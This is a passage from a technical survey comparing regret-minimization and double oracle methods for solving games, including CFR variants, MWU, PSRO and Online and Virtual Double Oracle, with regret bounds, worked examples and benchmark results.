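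CFR, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, runs a separate learner at every decision point, such as "holding a king, after the opponent has raised", so it does not need to keep a total for every complete plan. Each learner computes a counterfactual value for each action: the expected payoff of taking the action and then following the current strategy, multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves lead to this point. The product leaves out the player's own probability of getting there. An action's local regret is its value minus the value of the current mix. The player's regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the positive local regrets, so low regret at every point guarantees low regret overall. This holds for any rule that achieves low local regret, so MWU can replace regret matching. With either rule, the output is the average strategy, which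 weights each round's mix at a point by the player's own probability of reaching that point.

Two features of this set-up favour regret matching. Each decision point in poker offers only a handful of actions, so the factor of $\sqrt m$ is small. The scale of the losses also varies enormously between decision points, because counterfactual values are weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent lead there. If they lead to a decision point in one hand out of a thousand, an MWU learner with $\eta=0.5$ needs about 1,400 rounds to halve the relative probability of an action that loses a full point more than the best one. At a decision point that every hand reaches, it needs 1.4. Li and Huang (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, argue more generally that one step size does not transfer across a game tree and that tuning it for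 each game is impractical.

### Hedge inside CFR

Each round of CFR walks through the game tree, which takes nearly all the running time in a large game. If a player gives some action probability zero, the program can skip the branch below it when it updates the opponent's totals, since the opponent's counterfactual values there are all zero. Regret matching very often allows this because it gives many actions probability zero, but MWU never does because it gives every action positive probability.

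Brown and Sandholm's *Regret-Based Pruning in Extensive-Form Games* describes a program that also skips branches starting with one of the player's own negative-regret actions. It returns to such a branch in the earliest round in which the action's regret could be positive. With Rock's total at −4.5 and a gain of at most 1 a round, that is five rounds away. Regret matching+ can't skip rounds this way, because its totals never fall below zero.

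In *Dynamic Thresholding and Pruning for Regret Minimization* (2017), Noam Brown, Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm make MWU assign zero probabilities too. They set a threshold in every round and zero out any action whose probability falls below it. They prove that this raises Hedge's bound on the number of rounds by only a constant factor, which is plausible from the case of a single matrix game. If the threshold is $\sqrt{\ln m/T}/m$, the discarded rows have a total probability of at most $\sqrt{\ln m/T}$. Discarding them therefore adds at most that much regret per round and $\sqrt{T\ln m}$ in total, which is the same order as the regret bound. For a thousand rows and 10,000 rounds, the bound rises from 186 to 449. The program can then skip the parts of the game tree below the discarded actions.

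Their experiments showed a substantial improvement for Hedge. They also say the ability to prune is a primary reason CFR with regret matching became the most popular method despite its relatively poor bound. Pruning reduces the time per round, so a comparison that counts only rounds would miss this advantage.

In *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, Brown and Sandholm (2018) tried another relative of MWU, NormalHedge, at the decision points. NormalHedge has no learning rate and ignores actions with negative regret, and it had mixed results in parts of no-limit Texas hold'em. They also introduced a discounted version of CFR that beat CFR+, the best solver until then, in every game they tested. Later work mostly built on regret matching.

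### Discounting and prediction

Most newer solvers change how the totals accumulate or add a forecast. The last column below continues the hand calculation with the mix for round 3, after the opponent has played Rock and then Scissors.

| Rule | What it does | Rock, Paper, Scissors in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Regret matching | Keeps all totals | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
| Regret matching+ | Resets negative totals to zero | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
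| Discounted regret matching | Shrinks old totals before adding new regrets | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 |
| Predictive regret matching+ | Counts the latest regrets twice | 0.57, 0.14, 0.29 |
| Half-prediction regret matching+ | Counts the latest regrets one and a half times | 0.55, 0.18, 0.27 |
| MWU, $\eta=0.5$ | Exponential of the cumulative losses | 0.42, 0.33, 0.25 |
| Optimistic MWU, $\eta=0.5$ | Counts the latest losses twice | 0.51, 0.24, 0.24 |

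CFR+, discounted CFR and predictive CFR+ are CFR with the corresponding rule at each decision point. Discounted CFR has three parameters, usually set to 1.5, 0 and 2 (Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm, 2026). With these values, it multiplies positive regret totals by $t^{1.5}/(t^{1.5}+1)$ and negative ones by 1/2 after round $t$, and it weights round $t$ of the average strategy by $t^2$.

*Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (2020) reports that predictive CFR+ did much better than CFR+ and discounted CFR in most classes of games, but that prediction was less useful or even harmful in poker games and Liar's Dice. The size of the game did not explain the difference.

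Another weakness of predictive regret matching+ is that its totals can shrink, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate. The player's strategy then changes abruptly, making the opponent's forecasts inaccurate. In one game with three strategies per player, the exploitability of its average strategies falls no faster than $1/\sqrt T$, the rate of plain MWU. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by shifting the forecast so that the length of the vector of totals never decreases. Their rule is still scale-invariant, needs no learning rate and reaches a $1/T$ rate, although the constant depends on the game and they could not bound it by the number of strategies alone.

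They then ran it on that three-strategy game, Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice, a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, and a small Battleship. No algorithm was consistently best. Zhang and colleagues also gave optimistic gradient descent a learning rate that adapts to its own forecasting errors, separately at every decision point, and it mostly performed about as well as their regret matching rule. So a good part of regret matching's advantage over textbook methods seems to come from setting its own learning rate. If that is right, an MWU with an adaptive rate at each decision point could be far more competitive than the usual fixed-rate version, but they did not test one.

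*On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler repair, the half-prediction rule in the table. If the players update in turn, the rule's average strategies converge at the rate $1/T$ and its current strategies converge to a single equilibrium. Half is the only multiplier for which the paper's type of regret bound holds on every bounded sequence. On 15 sequential games, the rule usually needed fewer rounds and less running time than predictive CFR+ to reach a target exploitability. Predictive CFR+ with alternating updates had been the strongest method on most benchmark games, and it runs inside Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess. Yet nobody has proved a general convergence guarantee for it, even in matrix games. Plain MWU has had its guarantee since the 1990s, which is one reason theorists still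 use it for comparison.

### Solvers found by program search

Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a language model to rewrite the solver. Their system, AlphaEvolve, starts from the code of CFR+ and has the model modify how the solver accumulates regrets, derives the current mixed strategy from them, and averages the strategies. It runs each candidate for 1,000 rounds on four training games, keeps those with low exploitability, and repeats the process. The best program, VAD-CFR, ranked in the top three on all 18 evaluation games (the four training games and fourteen others) and first on 15 of them.

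They then removed its components one at a time and measured the damage on the fourteen games the search had not seen. Three components mattered:

| Component removed | Typical rise in exploitability on unseen games |
|---|---|
| Averaging starts only after 500 rounds | about 100 times |
| Strong discounting of negative totals | about 12 times |
| Forecast of the next regrets | about 8 times |

The discounting keeps between a third and a half of each negative total per round, which is close to the reset in regret matching+. A program with only these three components did about 24% better than the original on the unseen games, though its exploitability on the training games was typically about six times higher. The search had evidently fitted the original's other components to the four training games.

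An MWU player can also use all three components, by starting its average late, discounting old losses and using a forecast. MWU with a forecast is optimistic MWU. The result therefore doesn't show how much of VAD-CFR's lead over an MWU baseline would remain if the baseline used them too.

### What makes a comparison fair

Running MWU only at its worst-case learning rate can make it look bad, as in the example with one good row among a thousand, but tuning can give it an advantage that a user would not have in practice. Li and Huang measured this advantage for optimistic gradient descent. Across 240 random games, their parameter-free form of regret matching converged at a median of 0.72 times the rate of gradient descent with a hand-tuned step size, so it would need about 40% more rounds late in a run. A sensible test runs MWU at both the theoretical learning rate and one chosen on separate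 games, with equal effort spent on tuning MWU and the algorithm it is compared with. Discounted CFR's three parameters were also tuned.

Results also depend on which strategies one measures. Uniform averaging, which the standard MWU theorem uses, gives the first 100 of 1,000 rounds 10% of the weight. Linear averaging gives them 1%, and quadratic averaging 0.1%. If the early rounds are poor, this choice alone can separate two solvers by a large factor, as the 500-round delay in VAD-CFR did. Papers sometimes measure different kinds of strategies for different methods. *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (2021) compared the current strategies of optimistic methods, a family that includes optimistic MWU, with the linear average of CFR+. The optimistic methods did much better in Kuhn poker and a pursuit game, while CFR+ did better in Leduc poker, where the optimistic methods ran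 with a step size much larger than their theory allowed. The comparison is defensible because it uses each method's natural output, but it does not isolate the effect of the update rule. The definition of exploitability can also differ. Li and colleagues divide it by the number of players, so their two-player figures are half what this report's definition would give.

The number of rounds is a poor measure of computation, because a round of one method can take twice as much as a round of another. Some methods compute an extra set of losses in each round to improve their forecast, which takes four matrix-vector products instead of two, so Zhang and colleagues plot exploitability against the number of products. That count leaves out the update itself, which is slower for their rule than for predictive CFR+. Running time includes the update but depends on the code. Kim (2024), in *GPU-Accelerated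 Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, sped up CFR by a factor of up to 352.5 over one standard Python implementation and up to 22.2 over the C++ version, without changing the algorithm's purpose or guarantee. Differences of that size can hide the difference between regret matching and MWU, so the two need to run on the same code base.

The algorithms being compared should also receive the same information. An MWU that sees one sampled column a round is not comparable with a solver that traverses the whole tree. With alternating updates, which solvers in the CFR family usually rely on, the second player reacts to the mix the first player has just chosen rather than the previous round's mix. Nguyen and colleagues found a matrix game in which half-prediction regret matching+ converges to an equilibrium if the players alternate, while under simultaneous updates the exploitability of its current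 strategies stays away from zero. Li and Huang measured a speed-up from alternation that approached a factor of two on larger games. Comparing CFR+ with alternation to MWU without it therefore mixes the effect of the algorithm with the effect of alternation.

For the same reason, plain MWU is the natural baseline for regret matching or regret matching+, and optimistic MWU is the natural baseline for the predictive rules. Comparing plain MWU with predictive CFR+ mostly measures how much the prediction helps.

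The choice of games deserves as much care as the choice of settings. Greedy Weights, a method that chooses each round's weight during the run, came out of work on matrix games, and *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules* (2024) notes that it performed poorly in sequential ones. The length of the run also matters. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, most methods eventually overtook discounted CFR at high precision, so stopping early could have changed which method performed best.

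*Optimistic Regret Minimization for Extensive-Form Games via Dilated Distance-Generating Functions* (2019) compares CFR+ with optimistic methods from the mirror descent family, and their ranking depends on the game and the measure. On a small matrix game, the exploitability of CFR+ fell like $T^{-0.74}$, while that of the optimistic methods fell faster than $T^{-1}$. The optimistic methods kept their fast rate in Kuhn poker, but CFR+ reached equilibrium faster in games with deeper trees. When the aim was to keep regret low instead of computing an equilibrium, the optimistic methods could outperform CFR+ even in the deep trees.

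## Double oracle methods compared with MWU

MWU needs a weight for every strategy, and CFR needs a total for every action in the game tree. Double oracle methods start from one or a few strategies and add others only when they are good replies. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published the original method in 2003. Two recent versions run MWU on the strategies found so far, so comparing them with MWU mostly means comparing MWU on a few strategies with MWU on all of them.

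### Solving a small game and enlarging it

Each player keeps a pool of strategies. The method repeats three steps:

1. Compute an equilibrium of the restricted game, in which both players may use only the strategies in their pools.
2. For each player, search the full game for the best pure reply to the opponent's mix from step 1. The routine that does this is called a best-response oracle.
3. Add the replies to the pools. If neither reply beats the current mix, stop, because the restricted equilibrium is then an equilibrium of the full game.

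Here is the method on rock-paper-scissors when both players start with Rock:

| Iteration | Each player's pool | Restricted equilibrium | Best reply | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, Paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, Paper, Scissors | 1/3 each | None better | 0 |

In Rock, Paper, Scissors, double oracle's exploitability doesn't improve until the last step, and the pools end up containing every move. If the game also had a thousand moves that lose to Rock, Paper and Scissors, double oracle would take the same three iterations and never add any of them, while MWU would keep a weight for each of the 1,003 moves.

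In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Marc Lanctot and colleagues extended the double oracle method to games in which nobody can compute a best reply exactly. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), trains each reply with reinforcement learning. While the opponent's mix is fixed, finding a reply is an ordinary single-player learning problem, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used. PSRO then estimates the payoffs between policies by simulating games, and the solver in step 1 never needs a list of all strategies. If two players have 100 policies each and both add one, PSRO has 201 new pairs to simulate.

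In practice the pools often stay small. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) note in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that tens or hundreds of iterations are typically enough, even in games far too large to enumerate. They also note that researchers have used such methods on Barrage Stratego and StarCraft.

### When the pools grow large

The size of the equilibrium predicts the number of double oracle iterations poorly in both directions, although the usual explanation for the method's success is that the equilibrium uses few strategies. An exact solution does require the pools to contain every strategy in some equilibrium. In a random symmetric game, the equilibrium uses about half of all strategies, so the pools must contain at least that many.

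Zhang and Sandholm describe a guessing game in which one player picks a string of bits and the other wins only by guessing it. The equilibrium uses every string. After $2t$ iterations, the two players' pools contain the same $t$ strings, and the exploitability of the restricted equilibrium is about $1/t$ with payoffs between 0 and 1. Exploitability is therefore about 0.01 after 200 iterations, even if the game has a million strings.

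Their main counterexample is a game with a simple equilibrium that double oracle takes many iterations to find. Each player picks a number from 0 to $n-1$. The larger number scores 1, or 2 if it is larger by exactly one, and equal numbers draw. At the only equilibrium, both players pick $n-1$. Let $M$ be the highest number in either pool. The best reply to a mix of numbers from the pools is never above $M+1$, because $M+1$ already beats all of them and any larger number would score only 1. $M$ therefore rises by at most one per iteration. With random starting numbers, $M$ begins at about $2n/3$ on average, so double oracle needs at least about $n/3$ iterations on average, or 333,000 for a million numbers. Until $M$ reaches $n-1$, each player could always win by playing $M+1$, so exploitability stays at 1/2 or more when payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

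Optimistic MWU is guaranteed to reach an exploitability of 0.01 in this game after about 2,800 rounds, but each round updates a million weights per player. The players can also choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, so a few dozen states are enough to describe a game with a million strategies.

Changing how the method mixes the strategies in its pools does not remove the problem. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers every rule that picks the mix from the restricted game's payoffs alone, such as the restricted equilibrium or the uniform mix. For any such rule and any $N$, there is a symmetric $N\times N$ game on which the method either fails to converge or adds all $N$ strategies. This holds even if the equilibrium uses only $S$ of them, for any odd $S$, although a rule that knows the full game would finish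 within $S+2$ iterations. With $N=100$ and $S=3$, the method takes 99 iterations if it converges, while the rule that knows the full game takes at most 5.

A reply can do well against the current mix and still add little to the pool. Their method trains several candidate replies to different mixes. For each candidate, it estimates the lowest exploitability in the full game that any mix of the enlarged pool could achieve, then keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. In their experiments, this method reached lower exploitability than earlier PSRO variants with the same amount of simulated play.

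### Online Double Oracle

Ordinary double oracle needs both players to cooperate on the restricted game, and it settles on an equilibrium strategy even when the opponent is weak. Dinh, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Online Double Oracle*, replaced the equilibrium computation with MWU, so that a player can learn against any opponent. The player starts with one strategy and then, in each round:

1. plays the MWU mix over its pool and observes the losses;
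2. averages the losses over the current window, meaning the rounds since the pool last changed;
3. asks the oracle for the best reply to that average among all $m$ strategies;
4. if the reply is new, adds it, gives every strategy in the pool equal weight again and starts a new window.

If both players do this, the procedure is Online Double Oracle. Dinh and colleagues restart the weights because an arbitrary opponent may change its behavior, which would make the old record a poor guide.

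The regret bound comes from adding up MWU's bound over the windows. Let $k$ be the number of strategies in the final pool. The pool grows by one strategy at a time, so there are $k$ windows, and in window $i$ the player runs MWU on $i$ strategies. If window $i$ has $T_i$ rounds, the player's regret in it against the best of those $i$ strategies is at most $\ln i/\eta+\eta T_i/8$.

The best strategy in the pool is also the best of all $m$ strategies for that window, or the oracle would have supplied a better one and ended the window earlier. This can fail only in the last round of a window, when the new reply turns up. That round adds at most 1 to the regret, and there are at most $k-1$ such rounds. (The published proof leaves them out.) Finally, any fixed strategy loses at least as much over the whole game as the separate best strategies of the windows do. Therefore

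$$R_T\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Bigl(\frac{\ln i}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T_i}{8}\Bigr)+k-1\;=\;\frac{\ln(k!)}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}+k-1.$$

The best $\eta$ makes the first two terms add up to $\sqrt{T\ln(k!)/2}$, which is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\,k\ln k}{2}}.$$

Dinh and colleagues obtain this last expression by tuning $\eta$ separately in each window. Either way, the tuning depends on something the player does not know beforehand, the window lengths or the final $k$. Lowering $\eta$ during each window avoids this but increases the bound by a factor of about $\sqrt2$.

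### When this bound is smaller than MWU's

The bound does not contain $m$, but it contains $k$ outside the logarithm. Apart from the small term $k-1$, it is below MWU's $\sqrt{T\ln m/2}$ exactly when $k\ln k<\ln m$, or

$$k^k<m.$$

The sharper form with $\ln(k!)$ relaxes this to $k!<m$. Few pools are that small:

| Strategies in the game, $m$ | Largest $k$ with $k^k<m$ | Largest $k$ with $k!<m$ |
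|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 million | 7 | 9 |
| $2^{100}$ (the 100-hand betting game) | 22 | 28 |
| $10^{100}$ | 56 | 69 |

With 1,000 strategies and 10,000 rounds, MWU's regret bound is 186. Leaving out the $k-1$ term, the bound for Online Double Oracle is 166 if it discovers 4 strategies, 339 if it discovers 10, and 5,877 if it discovers all 1,000, which is 32 times MWU's bound.

No theorem gives the size of $k$. The 2021 version describes $k$ as depending linearly on the number of strategies in the equilibrium, while the journal version of *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) presents that link as an experimental finding. The link cannot hold in general. In the number-picking game above, every reply in Online Double Oracle is again a reply to numbers already in play, so the pools have to grow through a large share of all the numbers, although the equilibrium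 uses one strategy per player.

A player can guard against a large $k$ by combining Online Double Oracle with plain MWU. Dinh and colleagues run both and use another learner to shift play towards whichever does better. The combined regret exceeds that of Online Double Oracle by at most $2\ln2\approx1.4$, and that of MWU by at most $2\sqrt{T\ln T}$. In the example, the second limit is $186+607=793$, far below 5,877.

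Calling the oracle every round can be slow when each reply takes hours of training. Dinh and colleagues therefore also let the player add a strategy only when its advantage over the pool in the current window exceeds a threshold, such as the square root of the window's length. This adds at most order $\sqrt{kT}$ to the regret.

The timing of expansions also matters in sequential games. Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games*, run CFR on a restricted game tree that grows with each new reply. The tree can grow at most as many times as the players have decision points. An earlier method, XDO, solves each restricted game to half the exploitability of the last. Each halving can take four times as many rounds, so after ten expansions a stage can take about a million times as many rounds as the first. Checking for new replies at fixed intervals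 avoids this growth. Their fixed-interval version converged much faster than XDO and Online Double Oracle on poker and board games, but was only competitive with the best solvers that work on the whole tree.

### Experiments with Online Double Oracle

Dinh and colleagues tested Online Double Oracle on 15 matrix games built from real and artificial competitions. Here are six of them:

| Game | Strategies | Strategies in the equilibrium |
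|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto (5 units, 4 fields) | 56 | 6 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 880 | 1 |
| AlphaStar league (StarCraft agents) | 888 | 3 |
| Disc game | 1,000 | 27 |
| Connect Four | 1,470 | 23 |
| Go on a 3×3 board | 1,933 | 13 |

The Online Double Oracle paper compares its method with MWU on the full game, fictitious play, and double oracle with MWU as the solver for the restricted games, where every MWU step counts as an iteration. It plots exploitability against the number of iterations, using 20 random seeds for each method, but gives no table of values. Online Double Oracle did best in almost all 15 games. The text doesn't state the learning rate $\eta$ for the MWU baseline. The regret of MWU after 1,000 rounds can differ by a factor of 80 between two reasonable learning rates, so the baseline may not have run at a good one.

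The bound does not explain this success. Even if the method discovered only the strategies in the equilibrium, $k^k<m$ would hold in just eight of the 15 games, and in seven of those the equilibrium is a single pure strategy. Either $k$ and the bounds are a poor guide to performance here, or MWU ran with a poorly suited learning rate.

Another experiment measured $k$ on random matrices. As the number of rows grew with the number of columns fixed, $k$ rose and then levelled off. The plateau was higher when the equilibrium contained more strategies.

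Dinh and colleagues also had each method play against an MWU opponent. The Online Double Oracle player earned more on average than an MWU player in almost all games. But when MWU played against itself, both players used the same learning rate in a symmetric game, so they played identical mixed strategies and each earned exactly the value of the game in every round. The MWU player therefore could not have beaten its opponent, however good the method is.

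The experiments in Kuhn and Leduc poker compared methods by the number of calls to the oracle. Online Double Oracle beat the double oracle and PSRO methods, beat CFR in Kuhn poker and nearly matched it in Leduc poker. The PSRO methods received replies with random noise added, so that part of the comparison is harder to interpret. Against an opponent restricted to 20 pure strategies, Online Double Oracle also earned more than PSRO, which settles on an equilibrium strategy and does not try to exploit weakness.

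### Giving newcomers a history

Restarting the weights discards what the player has learned, which is why the bound contains $\ln(k!)$. Each window adds $\ln i$ because the player must find the best strategy for that window from scratch. *Virtual Double Oracle* avoids the restart by giving a new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been in the pool from the beginning.

Computing the weight of a new row strategy $s$ takes one payoff evaluation. Losses are linear in the opponent's mix, so the cumulative loss of $s$ after $\tau$ rounds is $\tau M(s,\bar Q)$, where $\bar Q$ is the opponent's average strategy so far, and $s$ is added to the pool with weight $e^{-\eta\tau M(s,\bar Q)}$. If two strategies in the pool have weights 2 and 1 and the new strategy has weight 3, the player uses the three with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Online Double Oracle would use each with probability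 1/3.

The proof follows the total weight, as for plain MWU. Between arrivals the total shrinks in the usual way. When a newcomer takes a share $q$ of the play, the total jumps by the factor $1/(1-q)$, so the logarithm of the total rises by $\ln\frac1{1-q}$. Starting from one strategy and adding these jumps gives

$$R_T\;\le\;\frac1\eta\sum_{\text{arrivals}}\ln\frac1{1-q}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

In the example, the new strategy adds $\ln2$ to the sum. If no new strategy ever receives more than half the play, the sum is at most $(k-1)\ln2$, and the tuned bound is of order $\sqrt{kT}$ instead of $\sqrt{kT\ln k}$. This bound is below MWU's when $2^{k-1}<m$, which holds for up to 10 discovered strategies out of a thousand, or 20 out of a million.

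The bound has two weaknesses. It measures regret only against the strategies in the final pool, so it ignores good strategies that the oracle has not yet supplied. Also, a new strategy can take far more than half the play. In the measurements reported with the method, the total cost reached 0.7 per discovered strategy in Kuhn poker and 4.0 in random 250×250 matrices. A cost of 4.0 means that a new strategy takes about 98% of the play when it is added.

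This happens because the reconstructed weights grow more extreme with time. With $\eta=1/11$, a new strategy that would have lost 0.1 less per round than another strategy over 1,100 rounds enters with $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ times its weight. The discounted version divides the exponent by $\beta$ when it sets the weights after a strategy is added. With $\beta=5$ the ratio falls to about 7, and with $\beta=50$ to about 1.2. Setting $\beta=1$ gives Virtual Double Oracle, and letting $\beta$ go to infinity gives the equal weights of Online Double Oracle.

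The experiments used $\eta=1/11$ for all versions and the same oracle, which each player called roughly every $50\ln k$ rounds. The measure equals exploitability with payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The values below are means over 5 or 10 runs after 200 exact replies per player:

| Game | Online Double Oracle | Virtual Double Oracle | Discounted, best $\beta$ | Double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
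| Kuhn poker | 0.0019 | 0.0018 | 0.0012 ($\beta=2$) | about 0 |
| Leduc poker | 0.0142 | 0.0097 | 0.0099 ($\beta=2$) | 0.0048 |
| Leduc poker, 8 cards | 0.0139 | 0.0078 | 0.0082 ($\beta=2$) | 0.0050 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.113 ($\beta=50$) | 0.012 |
| Liar's Dice, 5-sided | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.248 ($\beta=2$) | 0.104 |
| Colonel Blotto | 0.026 | 0.092 | 0.009 ($\beta=2$) | about 0 |

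The original double oracle has the lowest exploitability in every row. It solves each restricted game exactly, so it does best when only oracle calls are counted. Virtual Double Oracle has lower exploitability than Online Double Oracle in five games, but more than three times as much in Blotto.

The ranking changes when the oracle makes mistakes. In one test the oracle replaced a tenth of the actions in each reply with random ones, and in another it replied to only ten sampled opponent strategies. In both tests, Online Double Oracle had lower exploitability than Virtual Double Oracle in five of the six games, the exception being Kuhn poker. Early replies are noisy in these tests, and they continue to affect weights that are based on the whole history. The discounted version did best of the three in both tests, but its $\beta$ was the value that gave the lowest exploitability in the same test,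 whereas a user would have to choose it beforehand.

How the player mixes its pool also affects which replies the oracle finds next. In Leduc poker with exact replies, an equilibrium restricted to the final pool had an exploitability of 0.027 for Virtual Double Oracle and 0.051 for Online Double Oracle. Both figures are higher than the exploitability of the average strategies in the table, because the restricted equilibrium is computed without considering replies outside the pool.

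### A small hidden set of strategies

One way to guarantee a small pool is to assume that few strategies are useful. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) studies games in which each player has an unknown set of $r$ strategies, out of $N$, that do better than all the others whatever the opponent plays. Its example is a debate, where most strings of words are not grammatical. Every best reply in such a game belongs to the hidden set, so a pool that grows by best replies gains only useful strategies, and the number of restarts is at most about $r$.

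The new bound is on swap regret. A player has low swap regret if it could not have gained much by choosing a replacement for each strategy it used and playing that replacement every time instead. Low swap regret for every player leads to a correlated equilibrium, which is stronger than the coarse correlated equilibrium that low ordinary regret gives in general-sum games. Standard methods have swap regret of order $\sqrt{TN\ln N}$, and the new bound is of order $\sqrt{Tr^3\ln r}$. With a million strategies, a million rounds and $r=10$, the standard expression exceeds the number of rounds, so the bound is vacuous. The new one is about 48,000, or 0.05 a round, ignoring constants.

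The full algorithm of Buzaglo and colleagues also keeps ordinary regret at order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ when no hidden set exists. It uses Hedge twice, once on the pool and once to weigh the pool's advice against that of a second learner. The second learner adds random noise to the cumulative payoff of every strategy and plays the strategy with the highest total. The time per round does not depend on $N$, provided that an oracle can find that strategy. The paper includes no experiments.

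The assumption is strong, and it excludes the number-picking game, where playing 1 against 0 scores more than playing the highest number. In a game that satisfies the assumption, plain MWU would also find the hidden set, since every strategy outside the set falls behind by a fixed amount each round. The advantage over MWU is that the player never has to list the $N$ strategies.

### What a win over MWU shows

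Unlike plain MWU, Online Double Oracle runs MWU on a shorter list of strategies and uses an oracle. If the game matrix is small enough to store, the oracle adds no information, because the best reply to the average loss is the row with the smallest cumulative loss, which an MWU player with full information can read off its own totals. Follow-the-leader would play this row, the current leader. Online Double Oracle thus runs MWU on a shortlist of past leaders, and part of its advantage could come from moving faster towards the leader, as MWU with a larger $\eta$ or regret matching would also do. The published experiments on the 15 matrix games include neither regret matching nor MWU with a range of learning rates.

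The shortlist does save computation, because a loss vector against an opponent who mixes 10 columns takes a hundredth as many multiplications as one against a mix of 1,000. Suppose each player of a thousand-by-thousand game discovers 10 strategies. Guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.01 then takes about 460,000 rounds, over three times as many as plain MWU, but only $9\times10^9$ multiplications instead of $2.8\times10^{11}$. Optimistic MWU on the full game needs $2.9\times10^9$ multiplications, and sampled MWU reads $1.1\times10^9$ entries. Both of these guarantees hold without any assumption about $k$.

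The Virtual Double Oracle experiments do not include MWU on the full game. Their Blotto game has 66 strategies per player. Calling the oracle 200 times takes at least about 6,800 rounds of learning, and in that many rounds optimistic MWU on all 66 strategies is guaranteed an exploitability of at most about 0.0013. The best of the MWU-based pool methods reached 0.009. Optimistic MWU on the full game would have been a stronger baseline, and it takes little computation for games of this size.

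The oracle is valuable when there are too many strategies to list, because plain MWU cannot run. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) measures this value by assuming that each oracle call takes constant time. Its algorithm reaches an average regret of $\varepsilon$ in total time of about $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $N/\varepsilon^2$ for MWU without an oracle. For a million strategies and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these are about $10^5$ and $10^8$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. After the same number of rounds, the algorithm's regret bound is worse than MWU's by a factor that grows like $N^{1/4}$, but each round takes so much less time that the total is smaller.

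They also proved that no algorithm with such an oracle can improve on $\sqrt N$ in general, even for finding the value of a zero-sum game to within 1/4. For the betting game with $2^{100}$ plans, $\sqrt N$ is still about $10^{15}$, so a double oracle method that solves a game of that size with a few hundred replies must be exploiting the game's structure. MWU can sometimes exploit structure too. In the betting game, the version of MWU that stores one number per action runs on all $2^{100}$ plans using a few hundred operations a round.
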